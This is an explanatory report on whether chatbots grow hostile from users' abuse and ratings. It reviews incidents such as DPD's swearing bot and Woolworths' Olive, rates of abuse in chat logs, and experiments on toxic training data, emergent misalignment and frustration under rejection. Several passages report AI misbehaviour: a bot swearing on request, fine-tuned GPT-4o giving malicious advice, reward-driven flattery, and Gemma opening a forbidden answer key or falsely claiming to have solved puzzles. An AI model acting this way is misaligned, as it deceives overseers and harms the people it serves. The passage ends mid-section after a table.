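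The bot swore to comply with a request, not to be hostile. Developers train general-purpose models to comply with requests, so training on angry customers isn't needed to explain the swearing. A bot with no effective rule against swearing would probably have done the same for a cheerful customer.

DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and it disabled the AI part of the chat. It did not say what the update had changed. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* reported that the update had somehow released the bot from its rules, but that appears to be the reporter's inference. DPD also said it had used AI in its chat successfully "for a number of years", which must mean since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the update may have replaced an older type of bot with a language model. A faulty system prompt or a disabled filter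 would fit the statement equally well.

An employee wrote the strange lines spoken by Olive, the phone and chat assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. In February 2026, customers reported that Olive had started talking about its family. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports that when one customer gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year. Olive told another customer that its uncle was one of the first fuel cells, and that this might be where it got its energy.

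Woolworths said a team member had written Olive's birthday responses several years earlier to make the assistant more personal, although they sound like a language model making things up. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026) prints the company's full statement. An article from The Conversation, carried by Mint, suggests that something resembling a birthdate probably triggered a matching "fun fact" in an old decision tree. Woolworths had announced a new version of Olive built with Google but had not yet launched it.

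The script may not explain everything. One person on X wrote that Olive had claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's "angry voice". Neither detail sounds like part of a birthday greeting. But the writer was repeating their own mother's account of a phone call, and some of it may have changed in the retelling. It is also odd that lines several years old drew so much attention within a few weeks. A recent change might have made Olive use them more often, or one Reddit post might have prompted other customers to come forward.

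The Conversation's author also found that Olive gave wrong prices for basic items, and attributed the errors to a weak connection between the language model and current price data. If so, Olive had two unrelated faults, and removing the birthday lines would not have corrected the prices.

Customer feedback did change Olive in the end, though not through training. People complained about the lines, and Woolworths deleted them.

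### Why the news is a poor sample

The causes in the five cases are quite different, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Incident | Where the words came from | Role of training on users' material | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Dictated tweets, plus replies of unknown origin | Probably some, but undocumented | The same neutral question asked early and late in the day |
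| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Stored private messages | Governed the choice of reply, not its wording | The response database, which ScatterLab says it erased |
| DPD, 2024 | The model, at the customer's request | None reported | Details of the system update |
| Grok, 2025 | The model, while reading hostile posts | None in the update; earlier training may have contributed | The same posts and instructions given to other models |
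| Olive, 2026 | An employee's script | None for the birthday lines | The deleted script |

Tay is the only case in which the operator linked hostility to training on users' messages, though the link appears in a catalogue published four years later. None of the five operators blamed ratings, but this is weak evidence that ratings are harmless, because the effects the theory predicts would rarely make the news.

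Incidents usually become public because someone posts a screenshot. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* that people try all sorts of things on humanlike bots and sometimes show off the replies online. This favours funny or shocking replies, such as Beauchamp's haiku about a useless chatbot, and users who are good at provoking them. Customers would have little reason to post about a bot that had become slightly colder when refusing refunds. In the earlier worked example with mostly flipped ratings, curt replies far outnumbered hostile ones, but a news story about that bot would almost certainly feature the hostile ones.

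Screenshots also leave out the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Daum News reported that Luda had handled 70 million chats before its suspension. If one in a million had produced an offensive reply, there would have been 70 such replies, more than three times the 20 screenshots that Kim said were controversial. The real rate could have been lower, or far higher if most users never shared what they saw. The screenshots don't show which is true, even if all 20 are genuine.

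Companies' explanations are also skewed toward causes that are quick to find and fix. DPD had to respond almost at once, and the obvious explanation was whatever had changed the day before. To establish that ratings had altered a model's tone, a company would need to compare versions of the model and perhaps retrain one without the suspect data, which few would do while reporters were waiting. Blaming an outdated instruction or an old script is also more comfortable, because the company can delete it the same day and announce that the problem is over. These explanations may be true, but outsiders usually can't check them.

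Gradual changes do occasionally attract attention. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, a problem it linked partly to their ratings, though the flattery was extreme enough to become a joke. Some ordinary-looking errors also surface when a customer loses money. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline did not allow this, and the mistake became widely known because Moffatt took the company to a tribunal and won. The bot's answer was neither rude nor amusing, and most customers who receive a similar one probably just pay the full fare.

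## What real user feedback contains

The screenshots people share tend to show a chatbot's strangest replies, but a company's logs also include the conversations nobody shared. Reported rates of hostile language in such logs range from under 1% of conversations to about 13% of messages, depending mostly on what the bot was for and what the researchers counted.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports on messages people sent to BlenderBot 3, the general conversation bot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in a sample to be poor, meaning off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. They judged 42% of those poor messages rude or inappropriate, which is 13% of the human messages in the sample, or about one in eight.

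Ju and colleagues infer that real data may contain a significant number of trolls. But the percentages count messages, and one person can send many insults. To test filters, the team labeled messages as "troll-like" by asking crowdworkers whether the last message was a good response, a test that a clumsy but sincere message also fails. BlenderBot 3 also wasn't a customer-service bot, and many people presumably came just to see what it would say. That makes it a poor guide to a shop's support chat, where most people arrive with a problem.

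### Feedback that nobody calls feedback

Users often give feedback in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in two large collections of logs. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat comes from a free GPT service whose users agreed to share their conversations. The team read 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first in each.

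The paper's labels, borrowed from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, cover one type of positive feedback, such as "Great job!", and four types of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. Much of the negative feedback is mild, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which the paper gives as an example of a user who is not fully satisfied. None of the labels measures hostility, so even a large amount of negative feedback in a company's logs may be mostly requests for revision.

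Liu and colleagues found feedback in the second user message of 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback. Later messages were often negative and rarely contained praise. The LMSYS share doesn't show how often users normally give feedback, because the team reused conversations in which earlier researchers had already found it. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but a small one. Satisfied users also tend to stop writing, which probably makes long conversations look worse than the service as a whole.

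The team used GPT-4o-mini to label millions of messages because there were too many to label by hand. On the fully labelled conversations, the model was right about whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time. Labelling every message as feedback would have been right about 67% of the time. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained some. On an easier set of short excerpts, its accuracy was 81.1%.

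When the model had to choose between positive, negative and neither, its accuracy on the full conversations was 55.4%. This is higher than its score on the simpler question, which is odd because merging two labels cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. The two scores were presumably calculated differently, so they are better evidence of poor detection than of exact error rates. Only 26% of the messages that the model labelled as praise were praise, so a company that used it to reward praised replies would mostly reward replies that nobody had praised. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better.

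### Praise for the wrong reply

Even genuine praise can mislead. Liu and colleagues compared toxicity scores for 6,000 user messages, some that led to praise, some that led to negative feedback and some chosen at random. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the team read, users tended to praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS prompts were attempts at jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

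The difference was small, and the detector had probably labeled many unpraised messages as praised. Such errors would more likely shrink a real difference than create a false one, though they could do either if the detector was less accurate on toxic conversations.

From the company's point of view, this praise is a flipped label, even if the user is sincerely pleased. The equivalent in customer service would be a customer thanking the bot for a refund that company policy forbids. Both are polite, so a toxicity filter would not remove the conversation, but training on it would teach the bot to grant such refunds.

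Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the mere fact that someone complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had ended in dissatisfaction, sometimes with the user's complaint in view and sometimes without it. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies. For comparison, they trained the same models on new replies to random requests, and with a method called KTO, which simply encourages replies that users praised and discourages those they criticised. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed. These are the scores for models trained on WildChat data:

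| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism as ratings (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

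Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions. On the long ones it did worse than ignoring the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. The team suggests that a model trained this way learns to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts its answers when the instructions are already complete. Most of Mistral's improvement seems to come from imitating a stronger model, since random requests worked about as well as requests that had drawn complaints. The benchmarks measure answer quality, not courtesy, so the effect on tone is unknown.

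### How often customers abuse service bots and staff

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) provides a figure closer to customer service. It covers messages to three bots, including CarbonBot, which tried to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets for their flights. At least three annotators rated each of 1,515 CarbonBot examples, and 6.7% of the ratings labelled the message abusive, including those at the mildest level, for messages that were impolite "but still conversational". The rates for the other two bots, a social chatbot and an imitation psychotherapist, were 27.2% and 21.2%, but the researchers selected those conversations for offensive keywords, so only CarbonBot's rate is natural. However, people had less reason to be angry with a bot selling carbon offsets than with one refusing a refund.

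Overt abuse was much rarer in conversations with a bot that booked appointments and transferred calls. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) took 555 conversations from a week of the bot's use, choosing stages where customers often became frustrated. Three experts marked the conversations in which customers were frustrated. The company's detector, a list of swear words, insults and words for negative emotions, caught only 1% of these, with no false alarms. The published scores imply that customers were frustrated in about a third of the conversations (roughly 180), so the list must have flagged about two. By that measure, fewer than one conversation in 200 contained an obvious outburst.

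The other frustrated customers mostly repeated themselves or rejected what the bot offered. In one example, a customer could come only after 6 pm because of work, and the bot suggested the next available slot anyway. When given the whole conversation, GPT-4o caught 96% of the frustrated cases, though about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

Clear figures on how often customers abuse human agents are hard to find. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of a firm whose agents received AI suggestions, reports that customers regularly swore, verbally abused agents and typed in capitals, but it doesn't give a rate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment was 0.14 for customers' messages, which is mildly positive, and 0.89 for agents' messages. Customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats. The agents' score is reassuring for a company that wants to train a chatbot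 to imitate such replies, although it is an average, so some replies could still be negative.

Industry surveys give much larger numbers, partly because some count workers who have met hostility rather than hostile conversations. The Institute of Customer Service in the UK found that 42% of frontline workers had experienced hostility in the previous six months. An agent who handled 30 chats a day would deal with more than 3,000 customers in that time, and a single hostile one would put the agent in the 42%. In a 2019 survey by the software company Freshworks, managers said that 83% of their chatbot conversations involved some abuse or swearing. The managers were probably guessing, because that figure is far higher than any researchers have counted. LivePerson, a messaging company, counted curse words in 38 million service chats in 2017, but the International Business Times report on it only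 compares groups, such as men and women, and gives no overall rate.

### Anger after a failed answer

Much of the anger in chat logs follows a mistake by the bot. Searchable, a British company that analyses how brands appear in AI answers, studied 8 million messages from volunteers who shared their chats with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A third of the US users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to CNews' *Каждый третий пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026). About 52% of the rude messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given wrong information or misunderstood the request, and 8% came after it had refused or lectured the user about safety. The volunteers may not be typical, and they were using general assistants rather than customer-service bots. In an earlier Tidio survey, reported in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*,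 nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots.

Searchable also found that chatbots fixed the problem in their next reply 24% of the time after a rude complaint and 35% of the time after a plain one. People may swear more when the problem is harder to fix, so this doesn't show that swearing makes the answers worse.

Support bots give customers many reasons to complain. In *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents*, Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues (2017) had judges read logs from two companies' bots. The judges marked 8.6% of conversations at one company and 8% at the other as so bad that a human should step in. In an example based on the logs, a customer asks for details of two flight quotes and the bot replies with instructions for renting a car. Those bots were much simpler than today's, but *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026)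 found a subtler problem when it tested recent models on simulated complaints. The models often gave reasonable individual replies but failed to follow a coherent plan for resolving the complaint.

The design of the service also affects how much anger appears in the logs, so two companies with equally patient customers could collect different amounts of abuse. QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* describes a study by Dootson and Huang of what happens after a chatbot fails. Customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only late in the chat that a human was available, but among those who felt highly involved in the service, learning this early provoked more aggression.

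### Telling an accurate complaint from abuse

An accurate complaint identifies something the bot or the company did wrong, while abuse attacks or demeans whoever is on the other end. A single message can do both, because insulting wording doesn't make a complaint false. "Third time I've asked, you useless robot" is both accurate and abusive if the customer has asked three times. In that case, deleting the message because of the insult would discard a reliable negative rating of the bot's earlier answers.

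Conversely, a polite message such as "Your colleague promised me a full refund yesterday" may be a lie. The claim can only be checked against the record of yesterday's conversation, because a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a message is true.

Some operators already treat criticism and abuse differently. The social bot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) apologised when a message was more critical than offensive, and otherwise changed the subject or asked why the user had said it. Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026 prohibits sustained and needless cruelty toward its Claude models but, as TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* reports, exempts ordinary frustration and pushback. A company could apply the same criteria of persistence and purpose to its logs.

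Annotators in *ConvAbuse* disagreed about borderline expressions such as "wtf", which some labelled explicit abuse and others not abuse at all. CarbonBot, which had no gender, attracted relatively more insults to its intelligence than the female-voiced social bot. A support bot would probably attract such insults too, and "are you stupid" is hard to classify when the bot has repeatedly misread an order number.

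### What the logs leave out

Logs rarely show whether a user meant harm. A troll and an exhausted customer can type the same sentence, and a single conversation may not be enough to tell them apart. Logs also leave out customers who have stopped using the chatbot. Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so the customers a bot has served worst may be missing from its later logs. If they are, complaints could fall even though the service has not improved.

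The amount of abuse in a log also doesn't determine what a model would learn from it. Depending on the loss mask, the same log could supply thousands of insults as target text or none.

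## Experiments that put hostile or bad text into training

What a model learns from bad text depends partly on how much of it there is. Researchers can measure this by training copies of one model on mixtures with different shares of bad examples. No published experiment of this kind seems to have used complaints from a company's customers. The closest ones used posts from an abusive internet forum, flawed answers written by people, and wrong advice that a model wrote on request; the wrong advice had the widest effects.

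### Forum abuse in a model's first training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text of all kinds. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points.

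Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the team scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. Toxigen includes hostile statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of unfinished texts that models tend to continue with abuse.

As expected, the models' output became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, up to 20%. The team's attempts to correct the models had surprising results. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, and lower scores are better. Steering means pushing the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

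| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

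The 10% model was more toxic than the other model before correction, but less toxic under every correction. However, strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Li and colleagues think that more exposure to abuse gave the model a more distinct internal representation of it. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their representations partly overlap. If abuse is rare in the training text, it overlaps heavily with unrelated concepts, and a correction aimed at abuse also disturbs them. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to store, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as the team added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected toxic text slightly better on average after training with 4chan posts, and a few parts of the network became especially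 good detectors.

This account fits steering best, because steering pushes along a single internal direction. It explains less about supervised fine-tuning, where the 10% model's advantage was under three points on both tests.

Olmo-1B is very small by current standards, and 4chan is far more abusive than customer complaints. The benefit was also limited, since steered models became more toxic again once the share of 4chan text passed 10%. The order of training is a bigger difference. In this experiment the correction came after the abusive text, but a company that trains a finished assistant on complaints adds the abuse last, perhaps with no correction afterwards. The scores without correction are therefore the closer parallel.

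### Narrow bad advice and broad bad behaviour

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, but it can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of those examples. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), looked for the same effect with ordinary advice.

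The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The team fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers, then asked it 44 questions meant to draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

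Every set of wrong answers produced broad misbehaviour, and the sets of correct answers did not. One copy of the model, trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance, listed robbing a bank first when the team asked it for ten ways to make money quickly.

Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones. A support log probably contains more subtly wrong answers than insults, and a company that screened its data only for rude words would miss those answers.

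Wang and colleagues got a similar result without giving the model bad text to copy. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and broad misbehaviour appeared in many of the areas they tried. Some of these models referred in their written reasoning to playing a "bad boy" persona. The effect was weaker in models with safety training than in versions without it. The grader was consistently wrong, which corresponds to flipping every label, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen at a company whose ratings are mostly honest.

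Smaller shares of bad data had less effect. With the total held at 6,000 examples, mild misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code examples were bad. The spread to other subjects looks more like a threshold, at least on a test with 44 questions, whereas simple copying should grow in proportion to the share of bad examples. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a safe limit, because other researchers have corrupted models with much smaller fractions of data designed for that purpose.

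Smaller shares of bad training data still changed the model's internal activity. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared the features active before and after fine-tuning and looked for those that controlled the misbehaviour. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies suppressed the misbehaviour. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the behavioural test still detected no misbehaviour at that level.

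The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on harmful advice makes the model more likely to write as a character who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss on the training examples. The model also takes on the character's other habits. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts this shift towards malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters but argues that the model also becomes worse at handling personas in general.

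Other work suggests that the effect has a common cause across subjects. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a small set of weights that contribute to it. When they removed those weights before fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow bad habit but misbehaved less elsewhere. Removing weights identified with one subject usually also reduced the spread of misbehavior from another.

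Choosing pretraining text carefully does not seem to protect a model against bad fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took four models, each pretrained on different data, and fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the three sets, including models that had behaved much better beforehand. So although Li and colleagues found that early exposure to abuse makes later correction easier, their finding is no reason to expect such exposure to protect against bad fine-tuning.

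The damage was easy to reverse in the OpenAI experiments. When Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, its misbehaviour almost vanished after 120 to 200 examples (they give both figures). Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that copy remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. By analogy, general training on good answers might stop a chatbot's bad habit from spreading to other topics without removing it from the topic where it began. A company whose bot had become curt about billing would do better to retrain it on good billing conversations.

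### Flawed answers that people wrote

The wrong advice in those experiments came from a model instructed to be wrong, so it was consistently bad, unlike support logs. An appendix to the OpenAI study uses text that people wrote for other purposes, which is closer to such logs. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on three flawed collections: 6,000 insecure functions from public software, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 broken or unsuitable entries from a general question-and-answer set. They compared the results with those from training on sound human-written code and answers.

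Some models gave misaligned answers after as few as five to ten training steps, but these models were also becoming incoherent. Once the team excluded versions that were too incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every collection. Flawed data did only slightly more harm than sound data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature, which was prominent after training on synthetic bad advice, was barely active.

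When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, a model trained on harmless Python code suggested a polite request and a "no trespassing" sign. It then recommended urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance", although its training data contained nothing like this.

The team suspects the cause was a mismatch between human writing and the way GPT-4o normally writes. They had GPT-4o make small, often nearly invisible changes to the human answers, and training on the new versions produced less incoherence and less misalignment. The facts and errors were presumably much the same, so the style must have contributed.

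This is probably the most useful result for a company with years of human support transcripts. It suggests that ordinary mistakes by tired agents are unlikely to make a bot malicious, but that training on the transcripts could still make it say odd things. Having the model itself lightly rewrite the transcripts first might reduce that risk, though it could also lose a policy detail that an agent had got right.

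This result should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the flawed datasets contained errors rather than contempt for customers, and the team says its experiments do not rule out emergent misalignment from more clearly malicious human text. Second, the original model also mattered. A version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and fine-tuning it on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate.

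### Replies that are only rude

A support log is more likely to contain impatience than criminal advice. No one seems to have published an experiment that fine-tuned a model on accurate but rude, sarcastic or impatient replies, from customer service or elsewhere, and then counted how often the model was hostile.

In the OpenAI study, several of the ten features that most strongly steered GPT-4o towards misbehaviour concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcastic fictional characters. Another responded to scathing reviews of entertainment and experiences, which use words like "pathetic" and "dreadful". This is indirect evidence that a contemptuous tone has some connection with harmful behaviour in GPT-4o. But the team activated these features directly, and training on a few sarcastic replies might activate them much less.

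The other evidence comes from the version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI had trained to comply with every request, including requests for cruel insults. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems, and most of the others were unrequested lists of insults or instructions for dangerous activities. Training a model to insult people on request may therefore lead it to insult people who haven't asked. But the training also covered many dangerous subjects, so it is impossible to tell how much the insults alone contributed.

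Training on curt but correct replies would probably affect a model's other behavior less than training on harmful advice does. An impatient agent who correctly explains a bill is still helping, and many basically decent characters in the pretraining text are short with people. An agent who mocks a customer and withholds the answer is more like the characters in the OpenAI experiments.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could take several thousand polite support replies and have a model rewrite 5%, 25% or 75% of them to be curt without changing any facts. They could then fine-tune a model on each mixture and measure the tone of its answers on both the original subjects and new ones. A second series with wrong but courteous replies would show whether tone or content caused any spread.

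### Anger within a single conversation

A bot can also become unpleasant because of what it has just read, as xAI's account of the Grok incident suggests. Experiments in 2026 measured how large this effect can be.

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) used transcripts of five real arguments about parking. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the argument so far and asked for the most plausible response by one person to another. ChatGPT's lines were milder than the real ones, but they became ruder as the arguments went on. In one argument, ChatGPT had a character threaten to scratch someone's car with a key. It also used indirect insults, such as "real tough guy, aren't you?", in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% of the human turns.

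The increase was gradual, at about one point every 15 turns on a scale where "you fucking idiot" scores roughly five. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to write dialogue for someone else, although the headline of Desmarais's (2026) Euronews report, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, could give the impression that it swears back at angry users. Rude replies are plausible in a shouting match, so the result shows that the model can follow an argument's tone, but not that an assistant answering as itself would do so.

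When researchers test assistants in their usual role, distress and withdrawal are easier to find than insults. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and ordinary questions and repeatedly told them they were wrong. The rejections were neutral, aggressive ("WRONG! This is pathetic.") or sarcastic. A judge model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10.

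Google's Gemma 27B reacted most strongly. Its average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, the threshold for high frustration. Google's Gemini models also showed distress, but under 1% of conversations with models from other families reached that threshold. The models mostly directed their language at themselves, apologizing at length and remarking on their own failure. Gemini Flash came closer to being curt when it said it would no longer respond to "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

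In this case, the developer's training influenced how a model reacted to rejection. Soligo and colleagues had raw and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies. The raw versions behaved in broadly similar ways. From a neutral start on the puzzles, the finished Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the raw version, while the finished Qwen and OLMo never did. An operator could therefore license a model that already has the problem.

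In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B had an average frustration score of 4.58 after four rejections of its replies to ordinary requests, against 0.33 in matched conversations without rejections. The score fell to near zero after one neutral message. If a support bot's frustration behaved the same way, it would disappear as soon as the customer changed the subject, whereas curtness learned in training would presumably persist.

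Repeated rejection also made Gemma more likely to break rules. Jhaveri and colleagues gave it chances to do so, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key, claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or agreeing with a false statement. It broke the rules 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key. A support bot under similar pressure might take a forbidden shortcut, such as issuing a credit without approval, but solving puzzles is very different from handling refunds.

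Polite training data alone may not make a chatbot's replies calmer. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 650 calm replies, mixed with general examples, but this did not make its replies less frustrated. Direct preference optimisation on 280 pairs, each with a calm reply and a frustrated one, cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The second method may have worked better because its data included replies to avoid as well as replies to copy.

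Jhaveri and colleagues had more success fine-tuning Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems and 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a mistake. This reduced the rise in frustration by 1.78 points, but a calm tone in the solutions made no significant difference compared with a neutral one. Training Gemma to have a joyful personality reduced frustration by 2.11 points, but the share of planted mistakes it caught fell from 41% to about 25%, a loss that would outweigh the benefit in a support bot.

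None of this work measured how assistants treat someone who insults them personally. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, did so with eight assistants in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code or planning, and escalated over five messages from frustration to sustained abuse. Three judge models then classified the replies. The table gives the results for the final reply, from 48 conversations per assistant:

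| Assistant | Ended the conversation or task | Stepped back but left a way to resume | Did some work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27.1% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 87.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 64.6% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29.2% | 91.7% |
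| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6.2% | 79.2% |

Both Claude models always said they were still available, but they seldom did any of the work in that reply. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 usually carried on. Gemini typically ended with a short "Understood. I will leave the conversation here" and didn't comment on the user's tone. A customer still waiting for a refund might well find that rude, even though it contains no insult.

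The assistants rarely ended a conversation until the abuse was severe. They ended none in the first three replies, four of 384 in the fourth, and 62 in the fifth. In a smaller set of conversations where the user stayed frustrated but made no personal insults, one of 64 final replies ended the conversation, compared with 11 of 96 on the same tasks with escalating abuse. An ordinary annoyed customer would therefore rarely cause an assistant to end the conversation.

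Guey and colleagues did not count insults by the assistants, so their figures cannot show whether any assistant was abusive in return. They also supplied no system prompt, whereas an operator would normally tell its bot how to handle abuse. The judges agreed well with human coders on endings but less well on the milder category of stepping back.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that insults and threats tend to build up over a session. The bot's worst replies may therefore cluster near the ends of long, angry chats. If a company fine-tunes on its bot's old replies without removing these, the next version could learn to abandon angry customers sooner.

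## Trials that train chatbots on users' ratings

Meta and OpenAI have both trained live chatbots partly on users' reactions, and both companies have published accounts of what happened. The bots became warmer or more flattering, and in one trial they said goodbye too often. Neither company reported that a bot became hostile to users. But none of these bots did customer service, where bots are often rewarded for resolving a case.

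### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward. Users left them on only about 0.1% of messages. The team preferred hearts to thumbs ratings partly because hearts predicted slightly better who would keep using the chatbot. If the share of replies a new user marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

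The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart from users, to predict how likely a reply was to get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, whether it was terrible or good. An angry user therefore had little influence on the data, because nearly everyone withholds hearts.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

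| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

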